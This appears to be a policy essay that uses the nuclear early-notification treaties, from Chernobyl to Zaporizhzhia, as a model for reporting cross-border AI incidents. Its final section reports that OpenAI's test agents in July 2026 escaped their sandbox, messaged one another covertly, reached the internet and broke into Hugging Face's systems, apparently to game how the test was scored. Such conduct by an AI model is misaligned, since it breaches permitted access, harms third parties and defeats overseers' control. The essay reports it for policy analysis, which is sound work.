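# Nuclear accident conventions as a template for cross-border AI harm

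## The Chernobyl fallout and the law in force in April 1986

The nuclear accident conventions are treaties on reactor accidents that do damage outside the country where they happen. Parties to the Early Notification Convention of 1986 must report such accidents to the states at risk. Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 report on the safety of their power plants and peer-review one another's reports. The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 set out who must compensate victims at home and abroad. The April 1986 accident at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine led governments to write the notification treaty within months and the safety treaty some years later. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a similar problem, since a system built in one country can do damage in another. The question is whether notification, peer review and compensation could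 work for AI too.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the agents built on them. A general-purpose model is trained on very large amounts of text and other data, so that it can write, translate, program and answer questions in many fields instead of doing one fixed job. An agent is such a model with tools that let it open web pages, run code, log in to other computers and carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. The definition does not list specific systems, because the most capable models of one year may be ordinary two years later.

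Cross-border AI harm is harm in one state caused by an AI system developed, run or released in another. It can take three forms. An agent running in one country may act on computers in another, for instance by breaking into them, as OpenAI's agents did to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. A developer may release a model in one country and someone abroad may misuse it, say for fraud or an attack on a power company. Or the people running a system may lose control of it and be unable to stop or correct it, and it may then cause damage in any country it can reach.

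### From the explosion to Gorbachev's address

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, during a test at low power. According to *Sources and Effects of Ionizing Radiation* (2011), a review by UNSCEAR, the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, the operators were running the reactor in an unstable state, its design had flaws, and an uncontrollable power surge set off steam explosions that destroyed the reactor and severely damaged its building. Radioactive material escaped for about ten days. The Soviet authorities began evacuating Pripyat, the nearest town, the next day, but gave neighbouring governments no warning.

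An alarm at Forsmark, a nuclear power plant on the Swedish coast north of Stockholm, alerted the outside world on Monday 28 April. Gate monitors detected radiation on employees who had crossed open ground from the buildings as they left the plant. The plant's managers found nothing wrong inside the reactor buildings or in the stacks, but they declared an alert and sent away everyone not needed to keep the plant running. UPI (1986) reported that day that 600 people left; Kyiv Post's *The discovery*, a much later account, gives about 800.

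The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) records the next few hours in detail. The institute heard from Forsmark at around 10 a.m. and had its emergency group together half an hour later. High readings soon came in from Studsvik, a research centre 200 km down the coast, and then from other Swedish plants, Finland and Denmark, which made a leak at Forsmark look unlikely. The decisive evidence came from a network of air samplers that Sweden's defence research institute ran to check whether countries were keeping to nuclear test bans. Its staff analysed a filter from the Stockholm station, and the proportions of the radioactive substances on it pointed to a reactor accident. They then checked the weather service's calculations, which showed that the air arriving that morning had passed over Ukraine, Belarus and the Baltic republics. By about 1 p.m. they had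 ruled out every Swedish reactor and had a list of five Soviet sites, including Chernobyl. That afternoon air force jets took more samples over the Baltic, partly to exclude the remote chance that a satellite with a reactor on board had fallen back to Earth.

A Swedish diplomat in Moscow telephoned three Soviet agencies responsible for nuclear power, and all of them said they had no explanation, according to Schmemann's *New York Times* report, *Soviet Announces Nuclear Accident at Electric Plant*. At 9 p.m., nearly 68 hours after the explosion, an announcer on Soviet television read a four-sentence government statement. It named the plant and mentioned a damaged reactor, aid to those affected and a commission. It did not give the date of the accident, the size of the release or any advice for people downwind. This was the first nuclear accident the Soviet Union had ever officially disclosed.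 Savranskaya (2020), in *Top Secret Chernobyl*, describes a declassified memo suggesting that the CIA, like the public, learned of the accident only on 28 April, first from Sweden and then from the Soviet announcement.

Details came slowly after that. Hans Blix, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for civil nuclear energy, arrived in Moscow on 5 May, and *Pravda* printed the first long report the next day. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev first spoke publicly about the accident on 14 May, eighteen days after the explosion. These dates come from *Chernobyl; Chronology of a Disaster* (2011), compiled by the anti-nuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor. Gorbachev denied any cover-up and proposed an international regime for the safe development of nuclear energy, a special conference in Vienna, a larger role for the IAEA, and the involvement of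 United Nations bodies such as the World Health Organization. Malone points out in *The Chernobyl Accident*, a 1987 law review study, that the exact sequence of events in the reactor remained unknown abroad for months. The Soviet government gave the IAEA its full report on 20 August, and experts from many countries reviewed the accident in Vienna later that month.

### Where the fallout went

Winds carried the first releases west and north, and later ones in all directions. Scientists usually map the fallout by caesium-137, which is easy to measure and has a half-life of 30 years. They measure its activity in petabecquerels (PBq), each equal to a million billion radioactive decays per second. UNSCEAR now estimates that the accident released about 85 PBq of caesium-137. Its 1988 estimate was 70 PBq, of which 31 PBq fell on Soviet territory (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2022). On those figures,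 more than half fell outside the Soviet Union, though the later correction to the total makes the exact share uncertain.

The Nordic countries received about 10 PBq of caesium. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection later calculated average deposits per square metre of 11 kilobecquerels (kBq) in Finland, 10 in Sweden, 5.1 in Norway and 1.2 in Denmark. These averages are a poor guide to local fallout, because most of the caesium came down with rain, which fell in some places and not in others. Around the Swedish towns of Gävle and Sundsvall, surveyors found more than 85 kBq per square metre, and 200 in some spots, while Sweden's far north had hardly any.

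Soviet authorities classed land as contaminated if it had more than 37 kBq per square metre. By that standard, UNSCEAR estimates that 150,000 square kilometres were contaminated inside the former Soviet Union and 45,000 outside it, an area slightly larger than Denmark. The Chernobyl Forum, a joint review by United Nations agencies and the three worst-affected countries, put the total for Europe at more than 200,000 square kilometres in environmental findings published by the IAEA. It placed 71 per cent of that area in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. That leaves a larger area in other countries than UNSCEAR's 45,000 square kilometres, but the two estimates are similar in scale.

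Individual doses abroad were small. UNSCEAR estimates that the 500 million inhabitants of European countries other than Belarus, Russia and Ukraine received an average of 0.3 millisieverts each over the twenty years to 2005, compared with about 2.4 millisieverts every year from natural background radiation. Because so many people were exposed, their collective dose was about 130,000 person-sieverts, slightly more than the 125,000 received by the general population of those three countries. The heavy individual doses, and the deaths from acute radiation sickness, were among people at the plant.

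### Deciding about food, milk and iodine

In the first weeks, iodine-131 mattered more than caesium. It has a half-life of eight days and reaches people mainly through milk from cows that have grazed on fresh fallout. The thyroid stores it, and small children get the highest doses because they drink the most milk for their size. Farmers can keep cows off the grass, and doctors can hand out stable iodine, which fills the thyroid so that it takes in less of the radioactive kind. Both measures work far better when taken early.

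Polish monitoring stations picked up the cloud during the night of 27 to 28 April. At Mikołajki in the north-east, the radioactivity of the air had risen 700-fold, according to *The first four weeks*, an account by Jaworowski, a radiation scientist whose Warsaw laboratory coordinated the measurements. Poland did not know how much the reactor had released or how long the release would go on, and the Soviet statement on the evening of 28 April was no basis for planning. The government commission that met overnight therefore worked from a worst case, according to *Iodide Prophylaxis in Poland After the Chernobyl Reactor Accident*, by the physicians Nauman and Wolff. On 29 April the commission decided to ban milk from cows on fresh fodder, supply small children with powdered milk and distribute iodine. The atomic energy agency had recommended iodine for children in 11 provinces. The commission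 extended it to the whole country because of the changing weather, the reactor's continuing emissions and, in Jaworowski's words, "socio-psychological factors". Within about four days some 10.5 million children had taken a dose. So had 7 million adults, although the authorities had not recommended it for most of them. About 6 per cent of the children had already swallowed tincture of iodine that their parents gave them in panic.

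Nauman and Wolff estimated how much protection was lost to the delay. They calculated that in the more exposed provinces, iodine taken on 29 April cut a child's thyroid dose by about 40 per cent, compared with 25 per cent on 30 April and only 8 per cent on 2 May. A prompt Soviet warning would have given Poland another day or two, and they extrapolate that protection might then have reached 53 or 67 per cent. These percentages come from a model of how the body handles iodine, and doses in most of Poland were low even without it. But some children in the more contaminated areas did exceed the limit that the commission had set for them. A Polskie Radio retrospective forty years later notes that Poland's own authorities also told the public nothing about the contamination for many hours, and that many Poles learned more from Western stations.

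Sweden had better data, thanks to its test-ban monitoring network and its own reactor industry, and chose differently. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection never considered iodine tablets necessary, though pharmacies sold more of them. It had cows kept indoors until grass samples showed that grazing was safe in their region, advised people not to eat parsley, chives and nettles while the restrictions lasted, and set limits for iodine and caesium in food. Its staff acknowledged that they had neither the information nor the time to weigh costs and benefits properly, and that they relied on common sense and rules of thumb. Sweden's emergency plans were mainly for accidents at Swedish plants, and outside the institute's own task force they covered 5 of the country's 24 counties.

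Swedish farmers avoided the worst effects because the grazing season had barely begun, but the last region was not cleared for grazing until 25 June. Reindeer were affected for longer because they eat lichen, which collects caesium. In the most contaminated districts, many carcasses held more than 10 kBq per kilogram, over thirty times the limit for food. Herding was the main livelihood of the Sami. Foreign tourists also stayed away, partly because newspapers abroad had exaggerated the radiation levels.

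Many other European governments withdrew fresh milk or changed cattle feed. UNSCEAR concludes that these steps, with the iodine given out in Poland, generally reduced thyroid doses in those countries to negligible levels. The late warning therefore did less harm to health in the Soviet Union's European neighbours than it might have, but it kept them from acting in the first two days and made them choose between doing too much and too little.

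### What international law offered

The broadest rule available to Sweden or Poland was the no-harm rule of customary international law, which arises from the settled practice of states rather than from treaties. The rule requires a state to take due care that activities under its control do not cause significant damage in other states. Lawyers trace it to the Trail Smelter arbitration between the United States and Canada, which ended in 1941. For years, a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, had sent sulphurous fumes into Washington State, where they damaged crops and trees. The arbitrators held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes fumes to injure people or property in another state, if the case is serious and the proof of injury is clear and convincing. Canada paid more than $350,000, and the smelter had to operate under controls meant to prevent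 further damage.

The legal scholar Van Dyke considers this case part of the foundation of all customary environmental law. In 1972, governments restated the rule as Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration, which gives states the "responsibility to ensure" that activities under their control do no environmental damage to others. According to a United Nations University study, they agreed on the wording easily because international law already linked a state's sovereign rights to this responsibility.

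The rule was harder to apply to Chernobyl than to Trail Smelter, which involved one factory, one valley and two governments that had agreed to arbitrate. The Soviet Union had given no general consent to be sued before the International Court of Justice, and without consent no international court could hear a claim. Because the rule requires only due care, a claimant would also have had to show that the Soviet state had been careless, which was hard while the Soviet Union held the facts about the reactor. Losses such as a season's discarded milk or a tourist who did not come were also hard to price. Van Dyke, writing well after the accident, regards the duty to compensate for nuclear injuries as firmly part of customary law, but still lists measuring damages and enforcing payment among the unsolved problems.

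The Paris and Vienna conventions let victims claim compensation from a nuclear plant's operator without proving fault, but the Soviet Union had joined neither, so Swedish and Polish farmers could not use them.

No general treaty obliged a state to tell others about a nuclear accident. On 28 April, before the Soviet announcement, Sweden's energy minister, Birgitta Dahl, said that whoever was responsible was breaking international agreements on warning and the exchange of information. According to an essay from the Laka Foundation, a Dutch archive on nuclear energy, the American secretary of state, George Shultz, held that international law required a state to inform others promptly of incidents with cross-border pollution. The no-harm rule can support Shultz's position, on the argument that a state which fails to warn its neighbours has not taken due care. But that argument rests on custom,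 and it leaves open how soon a state must report, to whom, and what it must disclose.

The IAEA had already published guidance on such questions. After a group of experts met in June 1982, its governing board told the director general to carry out their recommendations, and the agency published guidelines on mutual emergency assistance in January 1984. In 1985 it published *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange*, which covered releases of radioactive material that cross a border. Governments did not have to follow either set of guidelines, and the agency could not demand information about an accident. Its inspectors checked that states did not divert nuclear material to weapons, and it issued safety standards, but each state was responsible for the safety of the power plants it ran.

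The agency nonetheless became a clearing house for information during the emergency. Jaworowski, whose laboratory exchanged measurements with it from the first days, wrote in its bulletin that autumn that it had in effect become an international information centre, and proposed a permanent IAEA centre for early notification and warning. In September 1986, five months after the explosion, governments adopted the Early Notification Convention, which made the agency responsible for receiving accident reports and passing them on.

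## The duty to notify other states of a nuclear accident

Governments wrote the Early Notification Convention quickly. The IAEA's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, opened a special session in Vienna on 24 September 1986 and adopted the text two days later. The treaty was to take effect thirty days after three states agreed to be bound. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway did so by signing on 26 September, according to the United Nations' *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986), and the treaty entered into force on 27 October. Twelve more signatories, including the Soviet Union, China, Poland and the United Kingdom, declared that they would apply it provisionally while they completed their own procedures.

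Gorbachev's government had called for a notification regime in May 1986. It became a full party to the convention in January 1987, before Sweden or Poland, according to Overheid.nl's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, made up of 132 states and four international organisations: Euratom (the European atomic energy community) and the United Nations agencies for food, health and weather. All 31 countries with an operating nuclear power plant have joined.

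### What a party must report, to whom and when

Article 1 sets out the notification trigger, the condition that obliges a party to report, in three parts. The accident must involve a facility or activity of the party, or of people or companies under its jurisdiction or control. Radioactive material must be escaping or likely to escape. The release must have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The facilities and activities covered include any nuclear reactor "wherever located", fuel and waste plants, the transport and storage of nuclear fuel, and radioactive sources used in medicine, farming, industry and research or to power spacecraft. Because a likely release is enough, the duty can begin before any material has left the site.

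Once an accident meets these conditions, article 2 imposes two duties. The party must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the states that the accident may affect of the accident, its nature, its time and its location. It must then "promptly" send the information those states need to protect themselves. It may do both directly or through the agency. Because the duties are separate, a government cannot postpone the first message on the ground that it does not yet understand what happened. Article 2 does not set a deadline in hours for either duty.

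Article 5 sets out eight kinds of data for the second, fuller report:

1. the time, place and nature of the accident;
2. the facility or activity involved;
3. the assumed or established cause, and how the accident is likely to develop;
4. the character of the release, including its quantity, composition, chemical form and height;
5. current and forecast weather and water conditions;
6. the results of environmental monitoring;
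7. the protective measures taken or planned outside the site;
8. the predicted behaviour of the release over time.

Under Article 5 of the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, the Soviet television statement of 28 April 1986 would have met the requirement to identify the facility and part of the requirement to give the accident's time, location and nature. The Polish commission that met that night most needed the cause and likely development of the accident, the characteristics of the release, and its predicted behaviour over time. A party has to provide only the data it has at the time, but it must send updates until the emergency ends. Other states may use the information freely unless the sender marks it as confidential. Article 6 also requires a party to answer follow-up questions from an affected party promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable.

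Article 7 addresses a practical failure in 1986, when a Swedish diplomat telephoned three Soviet agencies and learned nothing. Each party must name the authority that sends and receives warnings, and must keep a contact point available around the clock. The IAEA must also keep a contact point available around the clock, and it maintains an up-to-date list of all contacts.

The agency's main duty under article 4 is to pass each notification on immediately to all parties, its own member states, any other state at risk and the relevant international organisations. A country can therefore receive the warning without having joined the treaty. The agency sends the detailed data only to those who request them.

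Under article 8, the agency also helps some parties set up their own radiation monitoring. To qualify, a party must have no nuclear activities and border a non-party state with an active nuclear programme. Almost no country qualifies now that every country with a working nuclear power plant has joined. North Korea signed in 1986 and never ratified, but its neighbours China, Russia and South Korea all run reactors, so they don't qualify.

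### How much the reporting state decides for itself

The state where the accident happens judges whether it must notify others. No article defines "radiological safety significance" by a dose, a level of contamination or a size of release. Poland and Sweden had already shown how far two governments could differ on this when they made opposite decisions on iodine. A government that does not want to notify can reason that whatever crosses the border will be harmless, and in the first hours nobody abroad has the data to dispute this.

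Some governments objected to the threshold. When Italy ratified in 1990, it called article 1 unsatisfactory and declared that states should report every accident, including those with effects only at home. Saudi Arabia took the same view. There is a good safety argument for this, because a fault that causes a contained accident in one country may exist in reactors of the same design elsewhere. But the treaty is meant to limit fallout abroad, and an accident whose effects stay within one country does not trigger it.

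Nuclear weapons are a larger gap. Article 1 does not list them or their tests, and article 3 provides only that parties "may notify" others of accidents outside that list. China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States each promised to report such accidents voluntarily. India protested that the treaty had "serious and inherent defects" because it treated states with and without nuclear weapons differently, and said that it was ratifying only in view of those five promises. Egypt and Sri Lanka stated that they interpreted the treaty in light of the same promises. The United Kingdom repeated its promise in 1990, saying that it would in practice notify the agency and affected states of accidents to military facilities or equipment. These statements may carry political weight, but the treaty does not make them binding.

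A state that believes its neighbour has broken the treaty must first negotiate. If a year passes without a settlement, either side may take the dispute to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice. Article 11 lets any state opt out of this procedure, and a state that does so can neither bring nor face a case under it. According to Overheid.nl, 37 parties have rejected the procedure in whole or in part. They include 14 of the 31 countries with working nuclear power plants, including the four with the largest reactor fleets: the United States, France, China and Russia. Without Russia's consent, Sweden could not have taken a late Russian warning to the court after 1987, just as it could not have taken Chernobyl there in 1986.

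The treaty sets no penalty for failing to report an accident, and it gives the IAEA no power to inspect a suspected accident or demand an explanation. The agency's duty to relay information begins only when it receives a notification.

Before the treaty of September 1986, Shultz could rely only on custom to argue that a state must notify others of a nuclear accident. Afterwards, a foreign minister could cite the treaty's requirement to notify "forthwith", its list of eight items of information to provide, and a named contact point.

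### The emergency centre, the portal and the severity scale

The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna receives the reports. According to an agency article reprinted by Energy Jobline, the centre has a permanent staff of 29 experts, with more than 200 other employees on standby. The centre runs day and night and moves to full operation when a report meets set criteria, such as the declaration of an emergency at a power plant.

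Reports arrive through a secure website, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE). The IAEA had been developing it since 2009 and launched it in June 2011, during the Fukushima emergency, according to World Nuclear News' *New IAEA system to streamline communications*. It replaced two older systems. The IAEA's leaflet *USIE* reports more than 1,400 registered users from over 150 member states and 19 international organisations. Only officials designated by a government or organisation can log in, so a notification reaches governments first, and the public depends on what governments and the agency then publish.

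Governments also use the portal when the treaty does not oblige them to. On 1 January 2024 the emergency manager in Vienna learned through the portal that an earthquake in Ishikawa, on Japan's main island, might have affected six of the country's nuclear power plants. The earthquake, of magnitude 7.6, had happened little more than an hour before. Inspectors found nothing abnormal. No release had occurred or looked likely, so article 1 did not require the message.

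The IAEA and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990 to tell the public how serious an event is, much as the Richter scale is used for earthquakes. It runs from 0, a deviation without safety significance, to 7, a major accident. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each step up represents a roughly tenfold increase in severity. The country concerned rates its own events.

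Most of the ratings published on the IAEA's *Events* page are low. In November 2026 Mexico's regulator learned that thieves had stolen medical isotopes in transit, and it filed the event three days later at level 1. In July an American trainee working with a radiography source received more than the annual dose limit, and the United States rated the event at level 2. Neither event threatened another country. INES gives regulators a routine way to publish small events like these, which article 1 leaves out, though filing them is voluntary.

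The European Union has its own notification system, the European Community Urgent Radiological Information Exchange (ECURIE), based on a Council decision of December 1987. A member state must notify the European Commission and the states likely to be affected as soon as it decides on widespread measures to protect its own population in a radiological emergency. This applies whether the cause is an accident at home or abnormal radioactivity that it has detected from elsewhere. The trigger leaves a government much less to interpret, because officials who are about to evacuate a town or ban milk do not first have to estimate doses in another country. The Commission then alerts all the other members, which must in turn report what they measure and what steps they take. The trigger makes notification faster, but the rule does not cover an accident that prompts no protective measures.

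The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a companion treaty adopted at the same special session, lets a party ask any other party or the agency for aid, whether or not the accident began on its territory. The other parties must promptly say whether they can help and on what terms, but they need not help. Parties tell the agency in advance which experts and equipment they could lend, and the agency passes on requests and can coordinate the response. The requesting state directs the work on its territory. It may have to reimburse the costs, although helpers may waive them and must consider the needs of developing countries. Unless it has opted out, it may not sue the helpers for damage they cause and must cover claims that others bring against them, except in cases of wilful misconduct. Without that protection, a state might hesitate to send people and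 machines to an accident it did not cause.

### Fukushima in 2011

The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant was the first since Chernobyl large enough to test the notification system, and it happened in a country that wanted to cooperate. A magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the east coast at 05:46 UTC on 11 March 2011, mid-afternoon in Japan. According to an IAEA timeline, the agency's on-call specialist for external events became involved at 06:42. The IAEA (2011) reported that its emergency manager learned of the earthquake, a possible tsunami and potential damage at four power plants. The agency was therefore already checking for problems at Fukushima before the reactors had released anything.

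Japan's government declared a nuclear emergency at 10:03 UTC. By 11:45, six hours after the earthquake, the IAEA (2011) had announced that the Japanese regulator had told it of a heightened state of alert at Fukushima Daiichi and that the plant had shut down. The Soviet announcement came 68 hours after the Chernobyl explosion. On this measure the system worked, and the contact points that article 7 requires were in place to relay messages.

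Japan's information about the Fukushima accident was poorer, and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Yukiya Amano, publicly pressed for faster and fuller reports and flew to Tokyo within a week of the earthquake. Much of the problem was that the tsunami had cut off power and instruments at the plant, so the operators themselves did not know the state of their reactors. Article 5 of the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident could not solve this, because it covers only the data a state has.

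Japan's severity ratings lagged even further. On 12 March, Japan rated the event at reactor 1 at level 4, an accident with local consequences (IAEA, 2011). France's nuclear safety authority announced on 15 March that the accident had reached level 6. Japan moved to level 5 on 18 March, and to level 7, the maximum, only on 12 April. Dalton (2011), in *Fukushima-Daiichi INES Rating Increased To Level 7*, noted that Chernobyl was the only earlier accident at that level. The authorities had at first rated the events separately, and World Nuclear News' *Fukushima moved to Level 7* (2011) lists eight entries, including two losses of cooling at level 5. The largest releases came in mid-March, so the official rating was two or three levels too low when foreign governments most needed guidance. INES is a poor alarm because a rating depends on facts that usually emerge late.

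Other governments and organisations meanwhile made their own measurements. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which runs a worldwide network to detect weapon tests, first detected radioactive material on 12 March at its station in Takasaki, about 200 km from the plant. Its other stations followed the plume across the Pacific, and within about two weeks traces had spread around the northern hemisphere. American aircraft mapped the contamination on the ground and found that its main strip ran north-west of the plant, well beyond the 20 km zone that Japan had evacuated.

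Other states' independent assessments of an accident can be wrong. On 16 March 2011, the United States advised its citizens to stay at least 80 km from the Fukushima Daiichi plant, partly because American officials mistakenly believed that a pool of spent fuel at reactor 4 had run dry. These officials had little reliable information from inside the plant, which only Japan could have supplied.

A dispute in April showed that it is unclear which events the treaty covers. The plant's owner deliberately released more than 10,000 tonnes of weakly contaminated water into the sea to make room for far more radioactive water. South Korea complained that it had received no proper warning, while Japan maintained that the discharge broke no international obligation. Article 1 leaves it to the state where the discharge takes place to decide whether a deliberate discharge during an accident is part of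 the accident, and whether this one could have affected safety abroad.

### Ruthenium over Europe in 2017

In early October 2017, laboratories across Europe began detecting ruthenium-106 on their air filters. This radioactive metal, which forms in reactor fuel and has a half-life of about a year, almost never appears in the air alone. No government had reported an accident. An Italian laboratory raised the alarm on 2 October through the Ring of Five, an informal network of radiation laboratories started by five northern European countries in the 1980s.

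In *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium from an undeclared major nuclear release in 2017*, Masson, Steinhauser, Zok and colleagues (2019) pooled more than 1,300 measurements, most from the network's members. The concentrations ranged from a few tenths of a microbecquerel to more than 150 millibecquerels per cubic metre of air, far too low to harm anyone. From the pattern of concentrations and the movement of the air, they placed the source in Russia's southern Urals.

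A damaged reactor releases a mixture of substances, including iodine and caesium, but the filters held almost pure ruthenium. That pointed to a plant that reprocesses used fuel by separating its components, and to a late stage of the process, after most other substances have been removed. Some filters also held a little ruthenium-103, which decays much faster than the rest. From the ratio of the two, Masson and colleagues calculated that the fuel had left its reactor only about two years earlier. Fuel is usually older when it is reprocessed, and they raised the possibility that the plant was using young fuel to make a strong cerium-144 source for a neutrino experiment.

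In a second paper, *Atmospheric modeling and source reconstruction of radioactive ruthenium from an undeclared major release in 2017* (2019), Saunier, Didier, Mathieu and colleagues used a weather model to work backwards from the measurements. They estimated a release of about 250 terabecquerels on 26 September. The most likely source area included Mayak, Russia's main reprocessing complex.

Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, denied any incident at its plants. In November the Russian weather service published measurements showing very high ruthenium levels near Mayak in late September. A Russian commission then suggested that a satellite carrying a ruthenium source might have burned up, but the IAEA had found no sign that any such satellite had come down.

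Other countries learned about the ruthenium release entirely from independent measurements, not through the treaty. Yet it is hard to show that Russia broke the treaty. The ruthenium crossed borders, but at levels without health significance abroad, so Russia could argue that the duty to notify never applied. France's radiation safety institute estimated that a release of this size in France would have required protective measures for people within a few kilometres of the site. An accident can therefore be serious where it happens and still fall below the threshold for notifying other states. The rule that Italy asked for in 1990 would have covered this release.

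Many laboratories change their air filters once a week, so the plume had passed over much of Europe before anyone analysed it. Nobody outside Russia could tell from the filters what had gone wrong, or whether workers and villagers had received dangerous doses.

### Reactors in war zones since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 raised a problem that the drafters had not provided for. Russian troops occupied the Chernobyl site on the first day and the Zaporizhzhia plant, Europe's largest, on 4 March. Ukraine's regulator kept reporting to the IAEA on both sites, although their data links failed at times. Article 1 covers accidents at facilities of a party or of companies "under its jurisdiction or control". At Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine has legal jurisdiction but Russia has actual control. If radioactive material were released there, both states could be bound to report it, and each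 would have a motive to blame the other.

The Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant has repeatedly lost the outside electricity supply it needs for cooling, and shells and drones have struck the site. No significant release has followed, so these events have not clearly triggered the duty to notify. Information about them has come instead from the Ukrainian regulator's voluntary reports, monitoring stations in Ukraine and neighbouring countries, and IAEA staff. Agency experts have been at Zaporizhzhia continuously since September 2022, and the agency later posted teams at Ukraine's other nuclear power plants and at Chernobyl. When a drone hit the protective structure over reactor 4 at Chernobyl in February 2025, the team there heard the explosion, and the agency reported within hours that radiation levels were normal.

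The notification treaty gives the agency no right to station people at a plant. The agency has been able to station teams in Ukraine because Ukraine invited it and Russia, which occupies the Zaporizhzhia plant, let them through. Governments have nonetheless treated the treaty as part of their preparations. *Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*, a yearbook article, reports that parties to that convention recalled the notification and assistance treaties in connection with the war at a review meeting, and that some said they were revising their emergency plans to account for cross-border effects.

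The same problem arose in the Gulf on 17 May 2026, when a drone damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates and the plant had to use diesel generators for backup power. The head of the IAEA told its board in June that radiation levels had stayed normal and nobody was hurt (IAEA, 2026). He had visited the plant and met the leaders of four Gulf states, and the emergency centre had experts on standby to travel to the region.

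### What independent monitoring can detect

Measurement is a check on governments because radioactive material is physical evidence. Each isotope emits radiation at characteristic energies, so a laboratory can identify it from the decay of a few atoms on a filter. Swedish analysts in April 1986 and European laboratories in 2017 drew their conclusions from the mixture of isotopes and the path of the air, without needing the cooperation of the state responsible.

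Europe now has much more equipment for detecting radioactive releases than it had in 1986. Automatic stations measure the radiation dose rate continuously, and the European Commission's data platform, EURDEP, collects readings from thousands of them in almost forty countries. The stations react within minutes, but only to fairly large amounts of radioactivity. Air filters can detect millionths of a becquerel per cubic metre, but sampling and analysis take hours or days.

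The IAEA's own platform, the International Radiation Monitoring Information System, maps readings that countries submit so that officials can see where to evacuate people or restrict food. It raises no alarm when levels jump (World Nuclear News, *International radiation mapping system launched by IAEA*), so someone has to notice the jump and decide to report it.

For a neighbouring country, the main weakness of measurement is that it comes too late for the earliest precautions. A station can detect a plume only when it arrives, but the installation state (the country where the plant is located) may know of the danger hours or days earlier. Nauman and Wolff estimated how much protection Polish children lost with each day that iodine was delayed, and only a notification could have allowed Poland to distribute it sooner.

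The two mechanisms also support each other. A government that knows its neighbours will find the fallout within days gains little by hiding a large release, and this gives it a stronger reason to report than anything in article 11. The pressure weakens as releases get smaller, as the ruthenium case shows, and it disappears for a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. No detector outside the United Arab Emirates would have registered the damage at Barakah. If the Chernobyl reactor had come close to exploding in April 1986 and then cooled down, a filter in Stockholm would have detected nothing.

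## Notifying other states of AI incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and entered the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. No treaty like the Early Notification Convention covers such an event. But OpenAI has since published dates for most of what happened, so we can work out who would have had to do what, and on which day, under a duty like the nuclear one.

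### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. To see their full ability, it had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have. The agents were meant to work separately and without the internet, but they found ways to leave messages for one another and get online. Hundreds of them joined in breaking into Hugging Face, without any person telling them to. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises an investigation by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could pass off improper answers as genuine.

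*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes earlier signs that the company missed. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July heavy agent activity knocked out an internal software service. Security staff opened an incident the next day, closed the weaknesses they knew about, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. The people leading that response did not know about the messages. By 8 July the agents were online again, and on 11 July they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

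Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI noticed it. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert inside OpenAI flagged unusual activity on its network. Investigators traced it to the agents and on 20 July connected it to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI told Hugging Face and, on 21 July, the public.

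OpenAI (2026) made the first public statement, which contained preliminary findings. A week later the company added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and a few more during other tests. It published its full technical report on 26 August.

Governments were less involved. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) note in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI informed the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. None of the sixteen entries in OpenAI's timeline is a message to a government. No rule obliged the United States to notify other states, whose governments could learn of the incident from OpenAI's website on 21 July, when the public did.

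OpenAI's admission came ten days after the first commands on Hugging Face's servers. The Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl accident 68 hours after the explosion, although its authorities had known within hours that it was serious. OpenAI took longer because for nine days it did not know what had happened, and it spoke within about a day of finding out.

### The breach under articles 1, 2 and 5

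Article 1 of the nuclear treaty covers the activities of a state and of companies under its jurisdiction. OpenAI is an American company, so an equivalent duty to notify other states would have fallen on the United States government, not OpenAI.

The treaty also applies only if radioactive material is escaping or likely to escape. The nearest equivalent for AI is an agent acting outside the environment meant to contain it. On that reading, the condition was met on 26 May, when an agent first reached the open internet, and again on 8 July.

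The next condition, that the release has crossed a border or may do so, would exclude almost no AI escapes. Wind carries fallout, so geography limits which states a nuclear accident puts at risk, but an agent with an internet connection can immediately reach a server in any country.

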